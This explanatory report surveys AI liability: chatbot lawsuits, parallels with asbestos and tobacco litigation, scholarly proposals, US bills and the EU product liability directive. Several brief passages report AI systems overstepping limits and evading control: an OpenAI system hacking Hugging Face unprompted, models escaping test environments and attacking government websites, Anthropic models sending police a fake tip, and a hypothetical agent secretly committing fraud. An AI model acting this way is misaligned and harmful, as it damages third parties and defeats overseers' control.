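A woman has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged an attack in which a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

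The injuries in such a case are immediate and nobody doubts who fired, so neither a latency period nor a scientific dispute delays it. The dispute is over whether the company had a duty to prevent the harm. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to make one person pay for another's crime. The best-known exception is a 1976 California case, which held that a therapist must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient has seriously threatened. Unlike a therapist with a few dozen patients, an AI company has software that processes millions of conversations and could flag some of them automatically. That makes it easier to argue that the company should have known, but flagging also produces many false alarms, each of which would expose a private conversation.

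Sometimes AI causes harm with no criminal to blame. In July 2026 an OpenAI system hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, on its own (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). A claim over that kind of harm could move quickly, because Hugging Face has its own engineers and lawyers and OpenAI has admitted the incident. Iowa, one of the eight states, has already made OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents a separate charge.

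### Many systems at once

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by hundreds of points within minutes and then mostly recovered. US regulators took nearly five months to publish an explanation. They found that one investment firm's automated program had begun selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts, and that other firms' programs had then rapidly bought and resold the contracts to one another. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a trader based near London with contributing to the fall by placing orders he meant to cancel. Economists still disagree about how much he contributed.

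Each program was doing roughly what its owner wanted and might have been harmless on another day. The same could happen when AI agents from different companies negotiate prices or manage supplies. A DES daughter was injured by one maker's pills, though she could not name the maker. When AI agents interact, there might be no single system that could have caused the harm alone. The *Borel* rule on indivisible injuries offers some help, but a claimant must first show that each firm's system contributed. After the 2010 crash, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, which reversed many investors' losses far sooner than any lawsuit could have.

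### Suing before the catastrophe

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. If a weapon made with a model's help caused an equally costly epidemic, a company worth $1 trillion could sell everything it owned and pay only about 6% of the damages. Shavell's problem of the firm with too little to lose would then apply to even the richest firms.

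Four nonprofits have sued to try to stop AI harms before they occur. On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three others asked a San Francisco court to order Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division to stop developing more advanced models. They did not ask for damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful, which include building AI that improves itself and releasing systems that can escape their developers' control. The day after the filing, no company had responded in court and no judge had ruled.

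The groups' first difficulty is showing an injury. California's unfair competition law lets private parties sue only if they have lost money or property, and the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. In 2023 the state's highest court accepted staff time spent responding to a challenged practice as such a loss. The US Supreme Court took a stricter view of diverted resources in 2024, so the groups would probably have had more trouble in federal court.

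The nonprofits also say the AI companies are creating a public nuisance. That theory succeeded over lead paint in California, partly because the counties proved what the paint companies had known. AI executives have described the danger in public, and the nonprofits quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%.

Judges can forbid a nuisance before it happens, but usually only when the harm is very likely, and the admitted 25% chance falls well short of that. The groups can answer that a 25% chance of disaster is far worse than a near-certain bad smell. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they also rely on recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and attacked government websites. Bot Mutiny mentions that four AI companies also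 face a separate suit, which accuses them of illegally agreeing to slow development.

Florida made a narrower request. It sued OpenAI in June 2026 and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not ruled by mid-November. After the September filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, but it did not say the lawsuit was the reason.

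| Suit | When the harm occurred | Filed | First ruling that let it proceed | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | February 2024 | October 2024 | May 2025, after 7 months | Settled January 2026, after 15 months |
| *Raine* | April 2025 | August 2025 | None reported | Undecided after 15 months |
| *Mobley* | From 2017 | February 2023 | July 2024, after 17 months | Hearing on the group claims due March 2027, after 4 years |
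| Public Citizen and others | Mostly still feared | November 2026 | None | No response from the companies by 13 November |

### Reasons to expect faster rulings than for asbestos

Garcia sued about two years after Character Technologies opened its chatbots to the public, whereas the first known asbestos suit came three decades after the first warning. The chatbot suit came sooner partly because people adopted the technology so quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, so even a rare harm soon produces enough victims to attract lawyers and researchers.

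There are also fewer firms to sue. Asbestos claimants ended up suing thousands of defendants, while most people who use a chatbot use one from a handful of companies and know which. Lawyers are also already organised to bring these cases. Bernard and Hendrix count thirteen complaints filed against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October 2026. The eight states among the claimants share the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages modelled on the case against Meta. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that specialises in such suits, brought several of the others, and many of its earlier suits are now part of a single California proceeding. Ira Lowe and Otto Pritchard had no comparable legal support when they sued the cigarette makers in 1954.

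Section 230, which delayed the social media cases, is a weaker defence for chatbot makers because a chatbot generates its own replies. The companies in *Garcia* relied on a free speech defence instead.

### Reasons to expect slower ones

AI causes no injury so unusual that it identifies the cause, as mesothelioma does for asbestos. Worldwide, about nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. If 700 million chatbot users died at that rate, there would be about 63,000 deaths a year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of those people would have talked to one shortly before. The same kind of coincidence made Bendectin appear to cause birth defects. Chat logs, which have no equivalent in the Bendectin cases, help a court to separate a conversation that encouraged a death from one that merely came before it. The logs will help less with depression or anxiety, where no single conversation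 matters much.

AI outputs also differ from user to user. Workers in a factory all breathed the same dust, so one good study could support all their claims. But two teenagers who type similar messages may get different replies, so a jury's verdict in one case is a poor guide to the other. That makes test trials less useful and group claims harder to sustain.

Claimants also don't always have the chat logs. In a case about a 13-year-old girl and Google's Gemini chatbot, the lawyers rely on her school's record of her searches, which, as Bot Mutiny notes, includes Gemini's replies only where she pasted or repeated them. They say Google is withholding the rest. Users may also have accepted terms that send disputes to private arbitration. Insulation workers' exposure involved no such agreement. A judge recently refused to enforce such terms against a customer of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, because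 the notice on the sign-up page was too easy to miss, but a company can fix that by redesigning the page.

As *Mobley* shows, several firms may stand between the developer and the person harmed. One company trains a model, another adapts it, a third sells it inside a product, and an employer changes the settings. Each can blame the next, and a court may take a year or two to decide which of them owes a duty before it considers the facts.

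Harms from downloadable models are even harder to trace. Once a developer has published a model, anyone can run a copy without the developer knowing, and there may be no log except the user's. Bengio and colleagues conclude that developers cannot recall such models, that users can remove their safeguards more easily, and that misuse is harder to prevent and trace. If criminals use one to write a fraudulent message, the victim usually can't tell which model produced it. Dividing damages by market share, as some courts did in the DES cases, would work poorly because models differ in how dangerous they are and nobody counts how often people use the copies.

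Bengio and colleagues describe obstacles to assigning responsibility but do not recommend who should pay. Developers have commercial reasons to withhold important information, scientists understand the inner workings of models poorly, and tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave afterwards. These obstacles make it harder to show in court that a company should have foreseen a particular failure. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting early risks locking in ineffective measures and waiting for proof leaves people exposed to harm.

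Finally, the product may be gone before a court rules. Adam Raine was using GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026, less than six months after his parents sued. An expert would need OpenAI's copy of the model to rerun his conversations. The company can also tell a jury or a regulator that its current model behaves differently, and may well be right. Johns-Manville sold much the same insulation for decades, so a ruling about its 1940 product still mattered in 1973, but a ruling about an AI model will usually concern one that the public can no longer use.

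Quick results seem likely only where a named service harmed identified people within months and their conversations with it survive. A first lasting win in such a case within a few years would be unsurprising. Claims of biased selection may also reach judgment within a decade, because a statute allows group evidence. Loss of skill, untraceable misuse and damage from many systems together share most of the features that delayed the older cases, and faster legal work will not remove those features.

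| Date | Chatbots and self-harm | AI hiring tools |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | 2022, Character Technologies and ChatGPT | 2010s |
| First credible warning | 2023, reports of a Belgian man's death after talking to a chatbot | 2018, reports that Amazon had dropped a tool that marked down women |
| Scientific consensus | None | None on how common the bias is |
| First suit | 2024 (*Garcia*) | 2022 (iTutorGroup) |
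| First lasting win | None | None |
| General settlement | None | None |
| Main regulatory act or withdrawal | 2025, Character Technologies ends open-ended chats for under-18s; 2026, California's companion chatbot law | 2023, New York City requires bias audits |
| Legal lag | No win yet after 3 years | No win yet after 8 years |

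## Should judge-made law be the main check on AI, given this record?

Courts can probably handle a case about a death that followed a recorded conversation with an AI, but probably not one about thousands of doctors slowly losing a skill as they rely on AI. Whether judge-made law should remain the main check on AI depends on what would replace it, and on whether regulators acted faster than courts on asbestos, cigarettes and lead paint.

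### The case for doing less

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) makes the most thorough recent argument for relying on general law. Dickinson, the law professor who thinks the social media companies have decent defences on causation, says people greet a new technology with wonder, then fear it, then pass laws against it. The Catholic Church at first praised the printing press as a "divine art". After printers spread Martin Luther's criticisms across Europe, the Church demanded approval before publication and drew up an index of forbidden books. In 1899 a Brooklyn newspaper warned that magazines were spreading a "brain-rot contagion". In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile crime, and publishers adopted a strict code because they feared the government would impose one.

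Dickinson gives several reasons why such laws turn out badly. Legislators have to guess how a technology will develop. Agency rules go out of date because they are so laborious to change. Large firms have the most to gain from influencing a law and can best afford to obey it. After Mississippi passed a law in 2024 requiring social media platforms to check users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there, and Mastodon, another small one, said it did not have the means to comply. Dickinson would rather let judges apply the existing law on fraud, injury, contract and property case by case.

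His history is good evidence that people exaggerate dangers, and the suits over Bendectin would fit into it. But his historical examples, comics and lifts, can't show how general law handles injuries that take decades to appear, which is where it did worst. Comics caused no such injuries, and when a lift kills someone, it does so at once and in a building with a known owner.

Asbestos litigation partly supports Dickinson, who credits the common law with both stability and adaptability. Clarence Borel's widow won under general law, without any statute about asbestos, but judges had recently changed that law. For insulation workers, stability and adaptability conflicted.

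The better evidence for his warning about early statutes comes from laws that shielded companies, such as Section 230 and the cigarette labelling act of 1969. Section 230 protected a young industry and kept protecting it after some of its firms had become among the largest in the world. A country that wants to rely on general law therefore has to refuse industries' requests for exemptions as well as campaigners' requests for new rules, and Congress did not manage that for either cigarettes or online platforms.

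### Liability without agreement about the risk

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, also prefers liability to detailed regulation, but wants liability to be stronger than it is now. Researchers, politicians and the public disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. A regulator has to settle that disagreement before deciding how much precaution to demand, but a court doesn't, because it waits for an injury and then makes the responsible firm pay. Weil writes that liability "scales automatically with risk".

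Weil was answering Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas law school, who supported a federal ban on state AI rules. According to Weil, Frazier thinks it is too early to rely on tort law because norms around AI are still forming, doubts that judges and state governments have the expertise, and expects small developers to struggle with different rules in every state. Weil replies that if governments know so little, it makes sense to put the cost on the firms, who know more. He adds that the basic rules of negligence are much the same in every state.

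The older cases partly support both Frazier and Weil. The mistaken verdicts over silicone implants fit Frazier's doubt about expertise. Weil is right about the basic rules but less so about the hard ones. American states, for example, split over market-share liability for DES in the 1980s and have stayed split.

Under liability, legislators may not need to agree about the risk, but the firm still has to estimate it in advance. Suppose a developer thinks its model has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, while outside experts put the chance at 5%. A $50 million precaution would remove the danger. The developer expects the precaution to save it only $10 million in damages, so it does not buy it, though by the experts' estimate the precaution would prevent $500 million in expected harm. Weil would answer that the developer knows its model best and has its own money at stake. That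 is a good answer if frequent small claims correct the firm's optimism, but not if the first claim comes from the disaster itself.

Damages also cannot scale with risk until someone can prove an injury and its cause, which took decades in the asbestos and PFOA cases.

### Negligence or strict liability

Weil favours strict liability because he thinks ordinary negligence is too narrow. If the driver of a heavy SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth making in such a heavy car. Similarly, he expects courts to ask whether an AI developer used the usual safety techniques, but not whether it should have built the system at all.

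In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence instead. One of his reasons is that a general-purpose model can bring large benefits to people who never pay the developer for them. Suppose a model earns its developer $200 million, brings other people $1 billion in benefits, and causes $300 million of harm despite reasonable care. Releasing it would produce a net benefit of $900 million. The developer would release it under negligence, because it would owe no damages, but not under strict liability, where it would lose $100 million.

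Without the $1 billion in outside benefits, the same release leaves society as a whole $100 million worse off. Under negligence, the developer still goes ahead unless a court asks whether it should have released the model at all. The choice between the two rules therefore depends partly on the size of the outside benefits, which is as hard to agree on as the risk.

Ramakrishnan thinks no version of tort law is enough. He argues that fear of being sued discourages developers from investigating dangers and disclosing what they find, when society depends on them to do both. He calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse" and says that rules set in advance are urgently needed. The asbestos companies and DuPont support his argument, since they hid what they had learned about their products.

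Two other American tort scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, think ordinary doctrines can handle most AI claims. Ramakrishnan's notes list Abraham's work on self-driving cars and Sharkey's on medical devices that use AI. Their view is plausible for those technologies because a car or a device usually causes a physical injury on a known date, and the victim knows which machine was involved.

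Physical injury is also the core of Ramakrishnan's account, though he would have courts extend negligence to some financial and emotional injuries when a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it. In Weil's main example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly sends fraudulent emails and steals identities. Dickinson goes further and includes defamation and deceiving consumers. But under all of these proposals, a claimant would normally have to show that she was harmed and which system harmed her. The 93 rejected job applicants in the earlier example could not do that under general injury law, and neither could the victim of a downloaded model that left no log.

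### Rules and certificates

Yonathan Arbel, Matthew Tokson and Albert Lin start from those gaps. Their paper *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that governments should regulate AI as a technology, from its development onwards, as well as its separate uses in fields such as hiring or medicine. Such rules do not require anyone to identify a victim.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), Matthew Scherer described the weakness of courts. They act only after somebody has been hurt and has sued, and each ruling settles one dispute and moves the law a little. Ward Stephenson's work for asbestos workers fits this description closely. Scherer proposed keeping liability but adding an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Makers of certified systems would be liable only for negligence, while sellers of uncertified ones would face strict liability.

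Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) centres on a similar bargain, but with private certifiers. Government would license private bodies to set standards and inspect developers who chose to join. In return, those developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of the models. This appeals to firms that would rather know the rules now than learn them from a jury in ten years, and private bodies can change standards faster than an agency.

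The opioid cases suggest what injured people might lose under this protection. Purdue's main argument was that other people had misused its pills. Equivalent protection for drug makers would have blocked many of the claims that ended in a settlement of about $60 billion. Ball's certifiers would prevent much of the misuse if they did their job well. But if they were lax, injured people would have no claim against the developer, and there would be no lawsuits that could expose the laxness.

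### Were regulators any quicker?

The long delay in court is an argument for regulation only if regulators acted sooner. The table compares how long courts and regulators took, counting from the date of scientific consensus.

| | Asbestos | Tobacco | Lead paint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | 1930, for asbestosis | 1964 | By the 1940s, for children who ate paint |
| First main regulatory act | 1931, British factory rules; 1972, US workplace limits | 1966, US packet warnings | 1978, US ban |
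| First lasting win | 1973, in the US | 2001 | 2017 |
| Regulators' lead over courts | 42 years in Britain, 1 in the US | 35 years | 39 years |

Regulators acted before the courts every time, but their first measures were often weak. The British asbestos rules left out insulation workers, and the warnings on American cigarette packets helped the tobacco companies in court. The federal government did not gain full power over cigarettes until eight years after Grady Carter collected his money. Lead paint is the clearest success for regulators over courts, but the American ban came 64 years after the first American warning, and long after several other countries had restricted the pigment in the early twentieth century.

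Regulators and courts were about equally slow to act for American asbestos workers. Workplace limits came 54 years after the first American warning, and *Borel* came after 55. Much the same ignorance and concealment delayed both. Anyone who argues that slow courts prove the need for regulators has to explain why AI regulators would be better informed than those of 1950.

The comparison is unfair to regulators in one respect, because asbestos, cigarettes and lead paint all went on sale without anybody's approval. Regulators then had to catch up with established industries that employed many people. A licensing requirement keeps a product off the market until the firm produces the required evidence. Frances Kelsey used this power to spare most American families from thalidomide, so there was no American mass tort to study. A list of famous lawsuits leaves out most of the products that regulators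 stopped in time. Licensing can also fail, as it did when the FDA approved OxyContin's label.

Regulators can also move quickly without a licensing system, though not always well. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the US government's reaction to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities the company announced in April 2026. On 12 June the government used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to a related model, Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. The government took about two months to act, whereas the first American limits on asbestos dust took half a century. But officials had to improvise with powers meant for other purposes and gave Anthropic no due process, so Bullock thinks Congress should write proper rules beforehand. He adds that an agency cannot hire and train the necessary experts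 in days or months, so waiting for a clear danger before creating the agency guarantees a late start.

### Faster evidence, and harm that nobody can undo

In some ways, evidence about AI builds up faster than evidence about dust or cigarettes did, because so many people use the same few services and the services keep records. History will be a poor guide if the evidence builds up much faster overall.

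AI products also change faster, so evidence about them goes out of date sooner. Ramakrishnan cites a report that performance on one standard coding test rose from 60% to nearly 100% of the human level in one year. A sound study of how people fared with a 2025 model may reveal little about the models on sale when a judge reads it. Quick evidence also helps regulators, so it reduces the delay in both systems but doesn't show which should lead.

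The case for acting early is much stronger when nobody can undo the harm. Suppose a product does $1 billion of damage a year until somebody stops it. If regulators stop it in year eight and courts would have done so in year ten, the regulators save $2 billion. Suppose a second product does no damage for five years and then causes a single accident costing $500 billion. Regulators in year eight and courts in year ten would both be too late, because only a precaution taken in the first five years could help. The threat of damages might have led the firm to take one, but few firms could pay $500 billion, so the threat is too small. For harms of this kind, the finding that regulators were also slow is a reason to start regulating earlier.

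Dickinson could reply that a bad law is also hard to undo, and his best example would be Section 230, which is now thirty years old. Legislators can limit that problem by giving a law an end date. They can also place the heaviest duties on the largest firms, which weakens his objection that rules protect incumbents. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, does the latter. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the bill's basic duties begin with models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. Only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to pay a licensed outside body to assess their safety measures continuously.

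The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophe as an incident of certain kinds that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. A first order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the government would have to justify the order there. The nonprofits suing in San Francisco want a judge to stop dangerous development, but a judge normally needs harm to be very likely first, while officials could act under the bill on a "foreseeable, material risk".

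### How regulation helps lawsuits and how it stops them

Countries have used both courts and regulators, and each has changed what the other could do. Federal investigators supplied much of the evidence in the opioid cases, and the FDA used papers from Rose Cipollone's lawsuit.

The FRONTIER Act could do the same for AI claims. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, undergo a yearly audit and publish a redacted version of the result. They would also have to report serious safety incidents to the government. A claimant who could show that a developer had broken its own plan would have strong evidence of carelessness. Penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation would also counter the problem Ramakrishnan identifies, because a developer that hid a danger to avoid lawsuits would risk a fine.

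Lawsuits can in turn make private auditors more rigorous. Illinois has passed a law requiring AI companies to hire auditors. Because each company chooses and pays its own auditor, Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by being lenient. He thinks only the uncertain threat of a later lawsuit would discourage a company from hiring one that approves everything. Ball's proposal would remove much of that threat for developers who joined it.

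A federal standard can also end state claims, as it ended John Durnell's over Roundup's label. The same could happen with AI if a licensed inspector approved a developer's safety measures and a jury later found them careless. Whether the verdict would stand depends on how Congress words the law.

### What Congress has proposed to override

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to one. Supporters of the ban were thinking mainly of state statutes. But according to a document on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, it would also have blocked wrongful death suits, for example over a medical AI that missed a fatal illness, because the Supreme Court treats common-law claims as a form of regulation. The ruling against Durnell a year later made that reading look stronger.

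Later proposals have been more careful, and most of those with published terms keep ordinary injury claims.

| Proposal | State law it would override | Common-law claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban (2025) | Most state laws specific to AI | Disputed |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Laws on how leading developers manage catastrophic risk, and most laws on digital replicas of people | Expressly kept |
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, for three years | Expressly kept, including product liability |
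| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Kept if they count as "generally applicable laws" |

The National Law Review describes the terms of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, and *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes those of the Great American AI Act. Trahan, a Democrat, negotiated the draft of the Great American AI Act with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. They and four other members then introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

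Bullock called the Great American AI Act the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode too much state law. Courts would probably judge a state law by what it does and ignore its label. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots for children might be overridden if companies could obey it only by training their models differently. The FRONTIER Act more precisely targets state safety laws like those of California, New York and Illinois.

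Courts can block common-law claims even when a statute expressly preserves them. The federal car safety law stated that meeting a federal standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court still barred an injured driver's claim that her 1987 car should have had an airbag. Regulators had deliberately let makers choose between airbags and other devices, and the Court held, by five votes to four, that a verdict requiring airbags would defeat that choice. A federal AI rule that let developers choose among safety measures could likewise block a claim that a developer should have used a particular one.

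None of these proposals has become law. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. If that federal duty replaced state negligence law, claimants could sue only on the terms Congress set. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that the two parties still disagreed about how far the bill should go. In October a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, EPIC objects to a Senate proposal that would protect large technology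 firms from some suits.

Targeted News Service reported that on 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow. The same day, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced a separate plan in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though states will go on making their own rules.

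## Which changes would make liability act sooner?

The Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules to keep AI safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is to make AI's creators liable for what they build, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear, Bloomberg says* (2026). If safety is to depend on lawsuits, it matters whether legislators can shorten the delays seen in older cases. Each cause of delay needs its own remedy, and governments or courts have already tried most of them on products other than AI.

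### Making firms keep records and hand them over

The sub-postmasters, the smokers and the West Virginians who drank PFOA all needed records that the other side held. The EU's AI Act requires certain high-risk systems, including software that screens job applicants, to record events automatically. Suppliers and employers must keep the logs for at least six months. These rules do not apply yet because amendments have delayed a core part of the act, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers split over bringing back AI liability rules* (2026).

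A six-month minimum for keeping logs is short compared with the time people take to sue. Megan Garcia sued eight months after her son's death, and Derek Mobley sued in 2023 over job applications going back to 2017. A company that kept logs no longer than required could have deleted most of the records of Mobley's applications before he filed. Keeping logs longer would fix that, but years of private conversations with chatbots would attract hackers and blackmailers. If companies kept only the conversations their own systems flagged, a victim whose messages the system missed would have no logs to use as evidence. No logging duty would cover copies of a downloadable model that people run on their own machines.

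Accident reports can reveal facts much faster than a lawsuit. Since 2021, American road safety regulators have required makers of automated cars to report serious crashes. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permit 22 days later. Cruise had left the dragging out of its first federal reports and later paid a $1.5 million penalty for the omission.

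Governments are extending such duties to software. Since 11 September 2026, makers of digital products sold in the EU have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and send a fuller account within 72 hours (*EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Since 2 August, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand safety information from makers of general-purpose models and fine them, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). In October, a White House group told AI firms to report incidents and repair the harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a fake tip during testing.

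These reports go to officials, so they help an injured person only if officials publish them or a judge orders their release. Once somebody sues, American claimants can demand the defendant's papers, but courts in much of Europe have traditionally given claimants little access. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets people claiming for product injuries obtain the relevant evidence if they show that their claim is plausible. If the company doesn't hand it over, the court presumes that its product was defective. The directive does not cover criminal trials, but under a similar rule, the court in Seema Misra's trial would have counted it against the Post Office that she never received the Fujitsu data. Judges can still protect trade secrets, so each new claimant may have to fight for the same papers, as the smokers' lawyers did.

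### What the EU directive changes about proof

The directive replaces a law from 1985 and applies to products that first go on the EU market from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, except free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Suppose a patient in Budapest has a seizure after following a chatbot's schedule for giving up her epilepsy medicine. Her claim would go like this:

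1. She must prove that the chatbot was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. She does not have to prove that the company was careless.
2. The court presumes a defect if the company withholds evidence, if its product broke a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
3. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the seizure if such defects typically cause such harm.
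4. If technical or scientific complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that the defect, or the causal link, is likely.
5. The company can rebut each presumption with evidence of its own.

The company could not avoid liability by pointing to its terms of use or to a third party's part in causing the harm. The rule on third parties could matter when a criminal misuses a model. But the patient's own fault could still reduce her damages or defeat the claim, so the company could still blame the patient, as tobacco companies successfully blamed American smokers.

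The rules help most when one person has one clear injury. In the earlier example of a chemical that raises cancer cases by 30%, the chance that the chemical caused any one patient's cancer is 23%, which few judges would call likely. The presumptions also carry some risk of repeating the mistakes made over Bendectin and silicone implants. Bendectin's maker could have rebutted the presumptions with its thirty-odd studies. The implant makers had done little research, so they would have struggled to clear their product, even though it probably did not cause the diseases blamed on it.

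The time limits are long by older standards. A claimant has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and the firm responsible. Her right to sue ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years after if the injury was slow to appear. Even the 25-year limit would have barred Clarence Borel's claim over the insulation he handled in 1936, because doctors diagnosed him 33 years later. Most harms from chatbots should appear well within ten years.

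Makers can also still avoid liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI developers might use this defence often, because pre-release tests predict a model's behaviour poorly. But the knowledge that counts includes what is learned while the product is under its maker's control, so a company that runs and updates its own model must take account of what researchers learn after launch.

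A directive tells governments what to legislate, and until they do, an injured person generally can't rely on it against a company. By August, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished legislating, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Slovakia has since passed its law. Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania had not by late November, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). Germany's parliament passed its version in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The new rules will cover apps and AI systems there from 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026).

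National versions of the directive will also differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland excludes the defence for undiscoverable defects, and that Finnish and Swedish drafts may make the presumptions easier to trigger than the directive does.

### The directive that the EU dropped

The new rules cover death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. They exclude purely financial loss and violations of personality rights, such as privacy or reputation (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). The 93 rejected applicants in the earlier example would therefore receive no compensation under them.

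In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which might have helped people bringing claims under their own country's law of fault. According to the European Parliament's summary, *AI liability directive*, it would have created a presumption of causation and let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems. A post on Verfassungsblog argues for the idea but criticises the text as weak. One passage seemed to exclude harm from human decisions that software had only advised on, and employers would say that hiring decisions are of this kind.

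The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". That May, the Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. Some lawmakers and member states tried and failed to save it (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*), and the withdrawal became official in October 2025. A commissioner told the Parliament a year later that national governments had been very reluctant (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). The Next Web links the decision to the Commission's campaign to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

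Socialist and Green members now want the rules back, while the centre-right says the AI Act is enough. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate that act, told Tech Policy Press that its fines can punish a company without compensating anyone. He is right about the fines, but the proposal would have left the hardest questions, such as what counts as fault, to each country.

American legislators have also proposed making claims easier to prove. The AI LEAD Act would let a court infer a design defect from the type of accident, without proof of the specific fault, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would make developers liable for some harms that AI agents cause to outsiders. The claimant would have to show that the agent's conduct would be a civil wrong if a person had done it, and that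 neither the user nor any firm that adapted the model intended or could have foreseen it. Lori Trahan's draft bill in Congress would also hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care, according to The Next Web. None of these changes would help a claimant who cannot tell whose system harmed her, the problem that market-share liability solved for DES.

### Paying for tests before anyone is ill

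When harm takes years to appear, some courts award medical monitoring, which lets exposed people recover the cost of regular medical tests while they are still healthy. Suppose a company contaminates the water of 10,000 people, and each needs a $300 test every year for 20 years. Under the usual rule, the company owes nothing until somebody falls ill. With medical monitoring, it owes $3 million a year from the start, which has a present value of about $32 million at a 7% discount rate. The tests would also catch some cancers early and give later claimants better evidence.

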